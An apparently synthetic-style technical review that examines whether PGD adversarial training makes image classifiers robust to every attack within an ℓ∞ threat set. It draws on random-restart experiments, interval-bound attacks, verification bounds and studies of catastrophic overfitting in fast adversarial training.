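# Whether training against projected-gradient attacks secures robustness to every attack in the threat set

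## The claim and the terms needed to test it

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. *Adversarial Robustness*, a set of tutorial slides by Mądry and Kolter, shows a photograph of a pig that an image classifier labels "pig" with 91% confidence. After the attacker adds a pattern of noise multiplied by 0.005, the picture looks the same to a person, but the classifier labels it "airliner" with 99% confidence. The attacker computes the noise from the network's gradients, the derivatives of its error with respect to each pixel. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) traces attacks of this general kind back to work on spam filters in 2004. The term dates from about 2014, when researchers found how small a change could fool a deep neural network.

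In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) proposed defending a network by attacking it during training with projected gradient descent (PGD) and training it on the altered images that PGD finds. They also argued that a network trained this way would resist much more than PGD. People use several versions of this claim, which differ in how much more they say the network would resist.

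### The threat set and the min-max objective

Anyone proposing a defence has to state what the attacker may do. Mądry and colleagues fix a set $\mathcal{S}$ of allowed perturbations, and the threat set of an image $x$ consists of every image $x+\delta$ with $\delta$ in $\mathcal{S}$. They mostly use the ℓ∞ norm, which measures a perturbation by its largest change to any single pixel. The threat set is then the ℓ∞ ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $x$, which contains every image that differs from $x$ by at most $\varepsilon$ at each pixel, so the attacker may change all the pixels at once.

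For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they set $\varepsilon = 0.3$ on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 pixels, so its threat set is a box in 784 dimensions. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, they set $\varepsilon = 8$ on a scale of 0 to 255. The radius has to be limited because an attacker who can change each pixel's value by more than 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale can turn every image the same uniform grey, and no classifier could then tell the images apart.

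The training goal is a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[M(x,y;\theta)\big]\quad\text{with}\quad M(x,y;\theta)=\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

$\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $x$ for an image and $y$ for its correct label, with both $x$ and $y$ drawn from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The loss $L$ grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. $M$ is the inner maximum, the highest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause at that image. The attacker tries to find this maximum, while the defender carries out the outer minimisation by choosing weights that make it small on average.

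A small enough inner maximum at an image guarantees robustness at that image. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. If the inner maximum is below ln 2 (about 0.69), the correct label has a probability above one half at every point of the threat set, so no attack in that set can change the answer, whatever its method. The objective is therefore the right one, and the difficulty is computing the maximum, which is NP-hard in general for neural networks.

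### How PGD searches

PGD approximates the inner maximum by taking small steps uphill. For the ℓ∞ ball the update is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}\left(\nabla_{x^t} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

where $x^t$ is the perturbed image after $t$ steps and $\nabla_{x^t} L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to its pixels. The function sgn keeps only the sign of each entry, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by the same amount, the step size $\alpha$, in whichever direction raises the loss. The projection $\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}$ then returns the result to the nearest point of the threat set. For a box this just means clipping. Suppose a pixel started at 0.50, has reached 0.795, and is due to rise by 0.01. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$ its ceiling is 0.80, so it stops there. Implementations also clip to the range of valid pixel values.

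The search starts at a random point in the ball, and an attacker can restart it from other random points and keep the result that is worst for the model. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of size 0.01 to train on MNIST and 7 steps of size 2 on CIFAR-10. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$ from the original image.

For each batch of images, PGD training runs PGD against the current weights, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. The justification is Danskin's theorem: under smoothness conditions, the gradient of the loss at the maximising perturbation gives a direction in which the inner maximum falls. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions do not strictly hold, since PGD finds only local maxima and the network is not differentiable everywhere. In an appendix, they repair the argument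 by shrinking the threat set to a region where the point PGD finds is the true maximum. The repaired argument is sound, but it shows progress only against an attacker confined to that region.

### Why low training loss proves little

Write $\delta_{\text{PGD}}$ for the perturbation that PGD returns. It is one member of $\mathcal{S}$, so

$$L(\theta, x+\delta_{\text{PGD}}, y)\;\le\;\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

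PGD training minimises the loss on the attacks PGD finds. This loss is a lower bound on the inner maximum, the highest loss that any attack in the threat set can cause, which the defender wants to be small. Reducing the lower bound does not necessarily reduce the maximum. The training loss can fall because the inner maximum has fallen or because PGD has become worse at finding it, and the loss curve looks the same in both cases.

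Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, contrast evaluating robustness using an attack with ordinary machine learning, where the loss on held-out test images is an unbiased estimate of the loss on new ones. The loss under an attack can only underestimate the worst-case loss on the images tested. Testing more images does not correct this, because the attack may miss the same kind of point on all of them.

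PGD can miss a successful attack even in a very simple setting. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) describes a linear classifier with one input and three classes. The threat set is an interval around the input. The classifier makes a mistake at the left end and is still correct at the right end, but by a narrower margin than in the middle, so the loss rises in both directions. A search that starts in the right half climbs to the right end and stops there without finding the mistake. PGD therefore fails half the time with one random start and a quarter of the time with two.

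Training can make such misses systematic. Mądry and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network on FGSM's single-step examples. It correctly classified 90.3% of unaltered test images, 95.1% under FGSM, and 0.0% under PGD. Training had minimised its bound on the worst-case loss very well, but that bound was useless as a guide to robustness against PGD. PGD is a much better search than FGSM, which is a reason to expect a smaller gap between the bound and the true worst case, but doesn't prove that the gap is smaller.

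Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients are uninformative to an attacker but its adversarial examples remain. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) gives a more geometric definition, under which a defence masks its gradients if their direction at an input is a poor guide to where the closest adversarial examples lie. For instance, a network whose output probabilities saturate at 0 and 1 can have a computed gradient of exactly zero. PGD then stays where it started, so the network looks robust.

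Masking was common among early defences. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on it. They judged that PGD training was one of the two that did not. They looked for symptoms such as a one-step attack beating an iterative one, or random sampling finding adversarial examples where gradient steps find none. They warn that these symptoms may not cover every case. A network could show none of them and still have a few high-loss points that gradients do not lead to.

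### Three claims under one name

Mądry and colleagues state the narrowest version of the claim outright. They restarted PGD from many random points and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjecture that an attacker who uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input "will not find significantly better local maxima than PGD". This report calls this the universality claim. It concerns first-order attacks, which use only the network's outputs and their gradients with respect to the input. If it holds, robustness to PGD would extend to all of them. A gradient attack that regularly finds much higher loss than PGD does would refute it. Mądry and colleagues accept that undiscovered adversarial examples may exist, since their exploration "does not preclude the existence of some isolated maxima with much larger function value", but they expect gradient methods to find such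 points only rarely.

Mądry and colleagues defend the restriction to first-order attacks by analogy with cryptography. Cryptographers typically assume a polynomially bounded attacker, whose computing time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, rather than one with unlimited time. Mądry and colleagues instead restrict the methods an attacker can use, arguing that the complexity of many machine-learning problems is poorly understood and that nearly everyone in the field optimises with gradients.

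The analogy is looser than it sounds, because a polynomial bound covers every algorithm that runs fast enough, including those nobody has invented yet, while a bound on method can exclude fast attacks. For example, it excludes an attacker who reads the network's weights and uses an integer-programming solver, even if the solver finishes in a second. By contrast, an attacker who sees only the network's outputs has less information than PGD uses, so it would count against the universality claim if that attacker succeeded where PGD failed.

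A stronger claim is that PGD measures robustness correctly, meaning that the share of test images that survive PGD is close to the share that would survive every attack in the threat set. This measurement claim compares PGD with the true worst case, while the universality claim compares it with other gradient attacks, which could all reach similar losses and miss the same isolated maximum. The universality claim also concerns loss rather than accuracy. An attack can reach much higher loss than PGD without lowering accuracy further if the gains are on images PGD already fools, and a tiny gain in loss can be enough to make the model misclassify an image.

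The strongest version of the claim is that PGD training produces networks that withstand every attack in the threat set. Some wording in the 2017 paper suggests this. The abstract describes a guarantee that "would protect against any adversary", and a later passage refers to models with guaranteed robustness, though the next sentence narrows this to a wide range of attacks that covers all current approaches.

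Later authors have often stated the conjecture more strongly in passing. *Towards Sharper First-Order Adversary with Quantized Gradients* (2020) describes PGD as "shown to be" the universal first-order adversary and concludes that a network trained on it is robust to any first-order attack. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) credits Mądry and colleagues with arguing that PGD can find the worst-case perturbation in the threat model, which is close to the measurement claim. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, writes that PGD reliably approximates the worst case, but still limits this to the first-order threat model.

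### Bracketing the true figure

Researchers measure robustness as the share of inputs a network still classifies correctly under attack. Taken literally, the claim that PGD training secures robustness to every attack in the threat set fails on Mądry and colleagues' own results. Their best CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly and 45.8% after a 20-step PGD attack. PGD therefore caused errors on 41.5% of the test set, in addition to the 12.7% that the network misclassified without an attack. These results leave open whether the remaining 45.8% are robust to every attack in the threat set or only to PGD.

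Attack accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after a given attack. True robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly at every point of their threat sets. Certified accuracy is the share for which someone has proved this. For the same network, test images and threat set,

$$\text{certified accuracy}\;\le\;\text{true robust accuracy}\;\le\;\text{attack accuracy}$$

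The right-hand inequality holds because a successful attack proves that the network is vulnerable on that input, but an attack can also miss a vulnerability that exists. A stronger attack can therefore lower the estimate without any change to the network. The MNIST network scored 93.2% against 40 steps of PGD from one start, and 89.3% against 100 steps from each of 20 starts. The left-hand inequality holds because a proof guarantees that the network is robust on an input, but the network may also be robust on inputs for which no proof was found.

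Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, divide verifiers, the programs that prove robustness, into two kinds. A complete verifier works with the exact set of outputs that the network can produce over the threat set. Given enough time, it returns either a proof of robustness or an adversarial example for every image, but it leaves images undecided if it runs out of time. An incomplete verifier works with a relaxation, a simpler and larger set that contains all those outputs. If the larger set contains no mistakes, the image is robust. If it contains one, the image stays undecided, because the mistake may be one that the network can never make.

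In an invented example, a network correctly classifies 95 of 100 unperturbed test images. PGD breaks 35 of those, so the attack accuracy is 60%. A stronger attack breaks 4 more, which lowers it to 56%. An incomplete verifier proves 20 images robust, so the true robust accuracy is between 20% and 56%, with 36 images unresolved. A complete verifier then proves 33 of those 36 robust and finds adversarial examples for the other 3, so the true robust accuracy is 53%. The PGD figure was 7 points too high, and the incomplete verifier's figure was 33 points too low.

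Brackets this wide occur in practice, and the verifier can account for much of the width. Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, report an MNIST network whose robust accuracy could be at most 48%. A computationally heavy verifier certified 22%. Running a lighter verifier first, and the heavy one only on what was left, raised the certified share to 36% with no change to the network. PGD-trained networks are especially hard to verify. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, notes that verifiers fail to certify them in a reasonable time, despite years of algorithmic progress. Low certified accuracy on such a network is therefore weak evidence that PGD has missed an attack, whereas direct evidence would be an adversarial example inside the threat set for an image that PGD had failed to break.

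An attack used to test the claim must stay inside the threat set. *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, a tutorial chapter, warns against judging a network trained for one threat set by attacks from another, such as testing a network trained for the ℓ∞ ball with perturbations that are small in Euclidean distance. Athalye and colleagues follow the same rule and attack each defence only within the limits its designers set. The accuracy of the MNIST network drops sharply once $\varepsilon$ goes a little beyond the 0.3 used in training. That drop matters a great deal to anyone deploying the network, but it has no bearing on whether PGD searched the 0.3 ball properly. Choosing which perturbations to defend against is a separate problem, which Mądry and Kolter call important but put aside. If the defender includes rotations in the threat set, PGD can search over them too, and a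 rotated image becomes a fair test.

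## Random-restart experiments on the attacker's loss surface

The universality claim came from an experiment on ten images, five test images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10. Mądry and colleagues started PGD at 100,000 uniformly random points in the ℓ∞ ball around each image and ran it from each point until the loss stopped rising. They did this on an ordinarily trained network and on a PGD-trained one, and plotted the final losses for each image as a histogram.

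For each image and network, the final losses were tightly concentrated, with no outliers. They were much lower on the PGD-trained networks. In a smaller experiment, Mądry and colleagues recorded the loss at each step of 20 runs per image. The loss rose similarly from each start and levelled off after a few steps, with the tightest clustering on CIFAR-10.

Mądry and colleagues also compared the runs' end points, because the result would mean little if every run had reached the same maximum. Pairs of end points lay about as far apart as two random points in the ball, and their perturbations were nearly at right angles. Along the straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle, which suggests separate maxima, but it stayed well above the loss at a random point. The loss surface thus seems to have many distinct maxima of about the same height. They compare this to the folk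 belief that training a neural network works because its many local minima have similar losses.

In 784 dimensions, two unrelated perturbations are almost always within a few degrees of a right angle. The right angles between the runs' perturbations therefore suggest that the runs ended in unrelated places, but not that they explored most of the ball. An MNIST ball has $2^{784}$ corners, or about $10^{236}$, and no feasible number of restarts could visit a meaningful share of them. Restarts are likely to find a higher maximum, if there is one, only if enough starting points lead to it.

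### What 100,000 restarts can rule out

Let $p$ be the share of the ball from which PGD would climb to a much higher maximum. The probability that $n$ independent random starts all miss it is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

If $p$ is one millionth and $n$ is 100,000, the chance of missing the higher maximum is $e^{-0.1}$, or about 90%. The experiment would usually produce a histogram with no outliers even though that maximum exists. Reducing the chance of missing it to 5% would take about three million restarts.

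By the same formula, if 100,000 runs on an image find no outlier, then with 95% confidence $p$ is below about 3 in 100,000 for that image. An attacker who relies on random restarts would therefore rarely gain much from continuing. But robustness to every attack in the threat set requires that no higher maximum cause a mistake, however few starting points lead to it, and a small upper bound on $p$ does not rule out such a maximum. Typical evaluations use far fewer restarts, and finding no outlier in 20 restarts shows only that $p$ is below about 14%, at the same confidence level.

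Mistakes can occupy a tiny share of the allowed inputs even in a very small network. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) tested a network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact methods had already checked 500 properties of this network and found counterexamples to 172. Webb and colleagues drew ten billion random samples per property and found no counterexample for 8 of the 172. They did not run gradient ascent from these samples, so their result measures the volume of the mistakes themselves. The set of points from which PGD would reach a mistake can be much larger, so PGD might have easily found counterexamples to some of these eight properties. On small image networks, however, complete verifiers have since found images on which PGD provably fails.

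The number of images matters as well as the number of restarts. In *mnist challenge* (2017), a public contest, Mądry's group released a PGD-trained MNIST network and ranked attacks on it until 2022. The network's accuracy was 92.52% against 100-step PGD with one start and 89.62% with 50 restarts. The best attack on the list, from August 2021, reduced it to 88.00%. So on at least 1.6% of the test images, another attack caused an error that 50 PGD runs missed. Five images picked at random would include none of these about 92% of the time. The original histograms could therefore be accurate for their five MNIST images without revealing the problem.

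Small differences between final losses can also matter, even when they are hard to see on a histogram. If the correct label and one rival share nearly all the probability, raising the loss from 0.67 to 0.71 lowers the correct label's probability from 51% to 49% and changes the network's answer.

In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) measured how random restarts alone affect accuracy under attack. They attacked a PGD-trained MNIST network with 200 large steps on 1,000 test images. Its accuracy was 92.7% with one start and 88.0% with 10,000. They ran the same attack on a network trained with clean logit pairing, a defence that encourages similar raw outputs for different training images. That network's accuracy fell from 29.1% with one start to 4.1% with 10,000, and their histograms show that only a few starts succeeded on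 some images. Restarts can therefore expose a badly distorted loss surface, and the much smaller drop on the PGD-trained network is evidence of its robustness.

### One attack repeated many times

All 100,000 restarts use the same loss, step rule and distribution of starting points, so if one of these is poorly suited to the network, every run has the same weakness. In the extreme case, gradient masking could leave the loss flat across nearly all of the ball, and the histogram would be a single spike. Agreement among restarts is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among different attacks.

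Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, found that uniformly random starting points in the ball differ pixel by pixel, but a robust network gives them nearly the same outputs. On one robust CIFAR-10 network, the average distance between the outputs for two such starting points was 0.38. Tashiro and colleagues instead chose a random direction in output space and took two gradient steps to move the network's output that way, which raised the average distance to 6.41.

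They then ran PGD from these more varied starts, with two fewer steps to keep the total computation the same. With 20 starts per image, the change in starting points alone modestly lowered accuracy on Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, from 46.06% with uniform starts to 44.45%. On the MNIST network the difference was only 0.1 percentage points.

The choice of loss can also limit an attack. Gowal and colleagues ran ordinary PGD with more and more restarts on four robust CIFAR-10 networks and found that the attack stopped improving. They then gave each restart a different loss, which raised the score of one wrong class relative to the correct one. Running this once for each wrong class was more effective than hundreds of ordinary restarts. AutoAttack, a widely used test suite, likewise combines several attacks.

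### Using interval bounds to choose where to search

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Gradient-based Attacks with Symbolic Intervals*, challenged the restart experiment directly. An ordinary gradient gives the slope of the loss at a single point, so following it can lead a search up a small local peak. Their interval attack uses a slope that summarises a box of inputs around the current point.

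Wang and colleagues get this slope from symbolic interval analysis, which computes linear lower and upper bounds on each neuron's value, layer by layer, that hold for every input in the box. The two bounds on the output are parallel. In their one-dimensional example, the input $x$ lies between 0 and 1, and the output is guaranteed to be between $2x$ and $2x+3$. Both bounds have a slope of 2, which they call the interval gradient, regardless of how the true output varies between them.

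The attack then proceeds as follows:

1. Start with a small box around the current image. While the bounds prove that the box contains no mistake, enlarge it, up to a limit of about half of $\varepsilon$.
2. Move the image along the interval gradient and clip it back into the threat set. If the network now misclassifies the image, stop.
3. Otherwise repeat for a fixed number of rounds, then run ordinary PGD from the point reached.

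A very small box adds little to the ordinary gradient, but over a large box the bounds become so loose that their slope may point the wrong way.

Wang and colleagues repeated the 100,000-start experiment on two images. No PGD run found an adversarial example on either image, and the losses fell between 0 and 1, similar to the original histograms. A gradient attack using Carlini and Wagner's loss function also gave concentrated losses. The interval attack used the same number of starts and found more than 50,000 adversarial examples, many with much higher loss. Wang and colleagues concluded that PGD is not the strongest first-order attacker.

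They picked these two images from those on which PGD failed and the interval attack succeeded, so the plots don't show how common such images are. But one such image is enough to show that 100,000 restarts can produce a tight histogram even when there is a much higher maximum elsewhere in the ball.

To see how often the interval attack helps, they ran it on 1,024 test images with three PGD-trained MNIST networks, all at $\varepsilon = 0.3$. The success rates below are the percentages of images that each attack got the network to misclassify.

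| Network | PGD success | Interval attack success | Gain in percentage points | Gain relative to PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two fully connected layers of 512 units | 39.2% | 56.2% | 17.0 | 43% |
| Five fully connected layers of 2,048 units | 34.4% | 44.4% | 10.0 | 29% |
| Convolutional network from the MNIST contest | 7.2% | 11.6% | 4.4 | 61% |

Wang and colleagues report that, across these results, the interval attack broke an average of 47% more images than PGD. The average gain was about 10.5 percentage points. The 47% is slightly too high. For the five-layer network, they print a relative gain of 38%, which matches the gain over Carlini and Wagner's attack. The gain over PGD is 29%, and using that figure lowers the average to about 44%.

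The largest relative gain, on the convolutional network, is also the least convincing, because the 7.2% baseline is about what PGD achieves there with a single start. According to the contest's leaderboard, 50 restarts raise the error rate to 10.4%, which accounts for roughly three of the 4.4 points. Gowal and colleagues later tuned PGD's optimiser, loss and step size and gave it 1,800 restarts of 1,000 steps each, which reduced accuracy to 88.21%, slightly below the interval attack's 88.42%. On this network, the interval bounds mostly saved computation. The gains on the two fully connected networks are harder to attribute to a weak baseline, because Wang and colleagues gave PGD the same running time there.

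Whether this refutes the universality claim depends on what counts as a first-order attack. Wang and colleagues describe the interval attack as using only first-order gradient information. But computing its bounds requires reading the network's weights, so the attack falls outside the claim under Mądry and colleagues' strict definition. The result is stronger evidence against the measurement claim, that accuracy under PGD attack is close to true robust accuracy, because any adversarial examples PGD misses count against that claim, however an attacker finds them.

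Training on the interval attack, an obvious response, is slow because the bounds take a long time to compute. On a small MNIST network, Wang and colleagues needed about 15.5 hours to reach an estimated robust accuracy of 80%, 47 times as long as PGD training took.

### The shape of the surface after PGD training

Later researchers measured the loss surface more directly. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) looks at how far the loss departs from a straight-line approximation. Write $\ell(x)$ for the loss at the original image, $g$ for its gradient there, and $\gamma$ for the largest gap between the loss and its linear approximation anywhere in the ball. Then every allowed perturbation $\delta$ satisfies

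$$\ell(x+\delta)\;\le\;\ell(x)+\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert_1+\gamma$$

where $\lVert g\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. A single FGSM step reaches a loss of at least $\ell(x)+\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert_1-\gamma$, so it comes within $2\gamma$ of the inner maximum. If $\gamma$ is small, no much higher maximum can be hiding in the ball.

The measured $\gamma$ was around 10 for CIFAR-10 networks trained with one or two PGD steps, and around 0.1 for those trained with four or more. This low $\gamma$ is the best available explanation of why restarts agree so closely on CIFAR-10. It isn't a proof, because $\gamma$ is itself a maximum over the ball, and a search that misses an isolated peak in the loss can miss the same peak when estimating $\gamma$. A gap of 0.2 in the loss can also change the answer on images near the decision boundary.

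PGD training doesn't smooth every network this much. Gowal and colleagues compared gradients at 100 random points in the ball around each of ten test images. The CIFAR-10 networks behaved almost linearly, but Mądry's MNIST network did not. This fits the attack results, since extra restarts kept finding mistakes by the MNIST network but soon stopped helping on CIFAR-10.

Mądry and colleagues' inspection of their MNIST network suggests a reason. Its first layer uses only 3 of its 32 filters, and each of these has a single non-zero weight, so the layer does little more than apply brightness thresholds to individual pixels. While a pixel stays below all the thresholds, small changes to it have no effect and its gradient is zero. A larger change, still within the allowed 0.3, might push it over a threshold, but the gradient that PGD follows does not reflect this.

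Deng, He and colleagues (2020) proved in *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* that PGD quickly gets close to a local maximum on a two-layer network with random weights. They also showed that the local maxima become more concentrated when inputs and perturbations are scaled down together, which may partly explain why the maxima have similar losses. The result applies to an untrained network with a Euclidean ball and a squared-error loss. It also requires the number of hidden units to grow like $d^{5/2}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. For an MNIST image that is about 17 million, before any constant factor, while the fully connected layer in Mądry's MNIST network has 1,024. The most important limitation is that the theorem guarantees only a local maximum, which PGD's critics already accept that it finds.

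Durgule examined whole PGD runs on two versions of a small convolutional network trained to classify Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale clothing images. One version was trained on PGD perturbations with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and the other with $\varepsilon = 0.2$. For each network, Durgule recorded one 20-step run on each of 3,000 correctly classified images. The average final losses were close, at 0.388 and 0.440, but a PGD attack with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ left one network with 8% accuracy and the other with 68%. Durgule concludes that networks with similar loss curves can differ greatly in robustness.

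That contrast mixes two threat sets. Durgule recorded the loss curves at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, where the two networks' accuracies under PGD were also close, at 73.0% for the one trained at 0.1 and 75.3% for the one trained at 0.2. At the first step, the average cosine similarity between successive gradients was 0.76 for the first network and 0.20 for the second, although the second was slightly more accurate. On this one small architecture, at least, a steady gradient direction was a poor indicator of robustness. The accuracies come from 20-step PGD with three restarts, so these results don't establish whether PGD missed adversarial examples on either network.

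## Training experiments that change the attack

When random restarts find no adversarial examples for a trained network, the network may be robust, or training may have shaped its loss surface so that this kind of search fails. To distinguish these cases, researchers train networks that differ only in the training attack and test them all with the same stronger attack. A network should stay accurate under the stronger attack if it has learned to resist perturbations in general, but not if it has learned only to defeat its training attack. Researchers can also run the stronger attack throughout training to see when accuracy under it diverges from accuracy under the training attack. Below, radii and step sizes for colour images are on the 0-to-255 scale, and PGD-10 means PGD with ten steps.

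### Networks that recognise the attack

Earlier training on FGSM, the one-step attack, gives reason for worry. Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network had no robustness to PGD, yet it did better on FGSM images than on unaltered ones. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had already found this higher accuracy on FGSM images in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), using ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their FGSM-trained network correctly classified 76.6% of unaltered images and 88.7% of FGSM images at ε = 8.

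They call the effect label leaking. FGSM uses the gradient of the loss for the correct label, so the pattern it adds to the image depends on that label. A single step is predictable enough that the network can learn to infer the label from the pattern. Kurakin and colleagues also trained with a one-step attack that avoids using the correct label by aiming for the class the network rates least likely. Accuracy under that attack at ε = 8 was 73.4%, a more believable score because it was a little below the 77.3% on unaltered images, as one would expect of a real attack. But this training did not make the network robust to an iterative version of the same attack, which left it with 3.0% accuracy, against 1.8% for an ordinary network.

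*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even when the attack does not use the correct label. The paper's explanation is that, after one-step training, the gradient at the original image is a poor predictor of the gradient at the perturbed image, so a full step along the original gradient can lower the loss.

In *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2023) tested directly whether the perturbation carries the label. They took FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 networks that had lost their robustness to PGD, gave each image a random label, and computed the FGSM perturbation for that label. A network that ignored the perturbation would predict the random label about 10% of the time. These networks predicted it about 40% of the time at ε = 8 and over 90% at ε = 16, where the perturbation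 almost entirely determined the prediction. In one network trained at ε = 8, removing a single first-layer channel cut accuracy under FGSM from 99.3% to 13.0% but barely affected accuracy on unaltered images.

### Collapse within an epoch

FGSM training often works well for a while and then fails abruptly, a failure that *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) named catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) recorded it around epoch 23 of a run on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. Accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD had been at most 5% higher than under FGSM, so FGSM had been a good substitute for PGD.

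*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) defines catastrophic overfitting as overfitting to a weak attack rather than to the training images. It also finds the failure with a one-step version of another attack, DeepFool. Catastrophic overfitting is distinct from robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy declines gradually, according to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025).

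Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved checkpoints often enough to time the collapse at about 75 batches. Across one interval of 100 batches, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. Pan then interpolated linearly from a running average of the weights, which stayed robust, to the collapsed weights. Along this path, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, while robust accuracy lost about 70% or more of its value. Gradient descent on the training loss would therefore hardly push the weights back toward the robust average.

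After the collapse, accuracy under PGD-3 with steps of 2 rose to 86%, although PGD-10 broke the same model. The model therefore also resisted a short iterative attack it had never been trained on. But PGD-3 was a weak test, since three steps of 2 from the centre of a ball of radius 8 cannot reach its edge.

Small changes to the one-step attack can determine whether a training run collapses. Wong and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8 and tested them with 50-step PGD and ten restarts. Training with FGSM started at the original image gave 0.00% accuracy, while starting it at a random point in the ball gave 44.01%. Lengthening the random-start step from 8 to 10 raised accuracy to 46.06%, but a step of 16 returned it to 0.00%. PGD-7 training reached 50.69%.

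Wong and colleagues suggested that the random start helps by exposing the network to perturbations from all over the ball rather than only its corners. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by moving every PGD-10 training perturbation to a corner. The resulting networks scored 50.64%, against 50.48% for ordinary PGD-10 training, so perturbations from the interior are unnecessary. They argue instead that the random start helps by making the average perturbation shorter. When they stopped training early, plain FGSM with a step of 7 did about as well (45.35%) as the random-start version (45.60%). *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) notes that later work prevented collapse with larger perturbations, so length cannot be the full explanation.

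The random start only postpones the problem. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, it raised the largest ε at which FGSM training works from 6 to 9, but accuracy at ε = 10 was still 0%. With longer training at a fixed radius, *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021) found that plain FGSM collapsed around epoch 30 and the random-start version around epoch 180. Success in a short run is therefore weak evidence that a longer run will succeed.

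### The loss of local linearity

If the loss $\ell$ were exactly linear inside the ball, FGSM would reach the inner maximum, and one-step training would use the true worst case. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure how close the loss is to linear by comparing the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point $x+\eta$ in its ball:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\eta}\big[\cos\big(\nabla\ell(x),\,\nabla\ell(x+\eta)\big)\big]$$

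This gradient alignment is 1 for a linear loss and near 0 when the two gradients are unrelated. In the run above, it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during the epoch when robustness collapsed.

Bending the loss surface can defeat FGSM. Suppose the loss rises over the first half of the FGSM step, then falls to a low value at the end. FGSM goes straight to the end and returns a harmless perturbation, while PGD takes smaller steps and stops near the peak. Training on FGSM's perturbations lowers the loss at the end of the step but not at the peak. Two findings are consistent with this explanation. Wong et al. found that PGD's perturbations tended to lie further inside the ball on a collapsed network than on a robust one. He et al. found that short FGSM steps fooled a collapsed network, while steps close to ε helped it.

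Andriushchenko and Flammarion also intervened on linearity by adding GradAlign, a penalty for low gradient alignment, to the training loss. With this penalty, FGSM training stopped collapsing, even at ε = 32. In a one-layer network with four filters, they traced the collapse to one filter that had become an edge detector and amplified small noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. These interventions make it likely that the loss of linearity causes the collapse.

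Researchers have not settled what makes the loss surface start to bend. Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues (2021), in *ZeroGrad*, attribute it to pixels with very small gradients, which FGSM changes as much as all the others, and leave those pixels out of the attack. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) attributes it to the concentration of the gradient in a few pixels, which may be the same problem described differently. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the perturbation to the trigger in a backdoor attack, a planted pattern that controls the network's output.

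### Collapse with more than one step

Multi-step training can fail in the same way. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained CIFAR-10 networks against several attacks, with five runs per attack and no early stopping. They then tested all the networks using 50-step PGD with ten restarts. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Training attack | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% |
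| FGSM, random start | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| PGD-2 | 48.43% | 9.92% |
| PGD-2 with GradAlign | 47.76% | 29.80% |
| PGD-10 | 50.04% | 33.24% |

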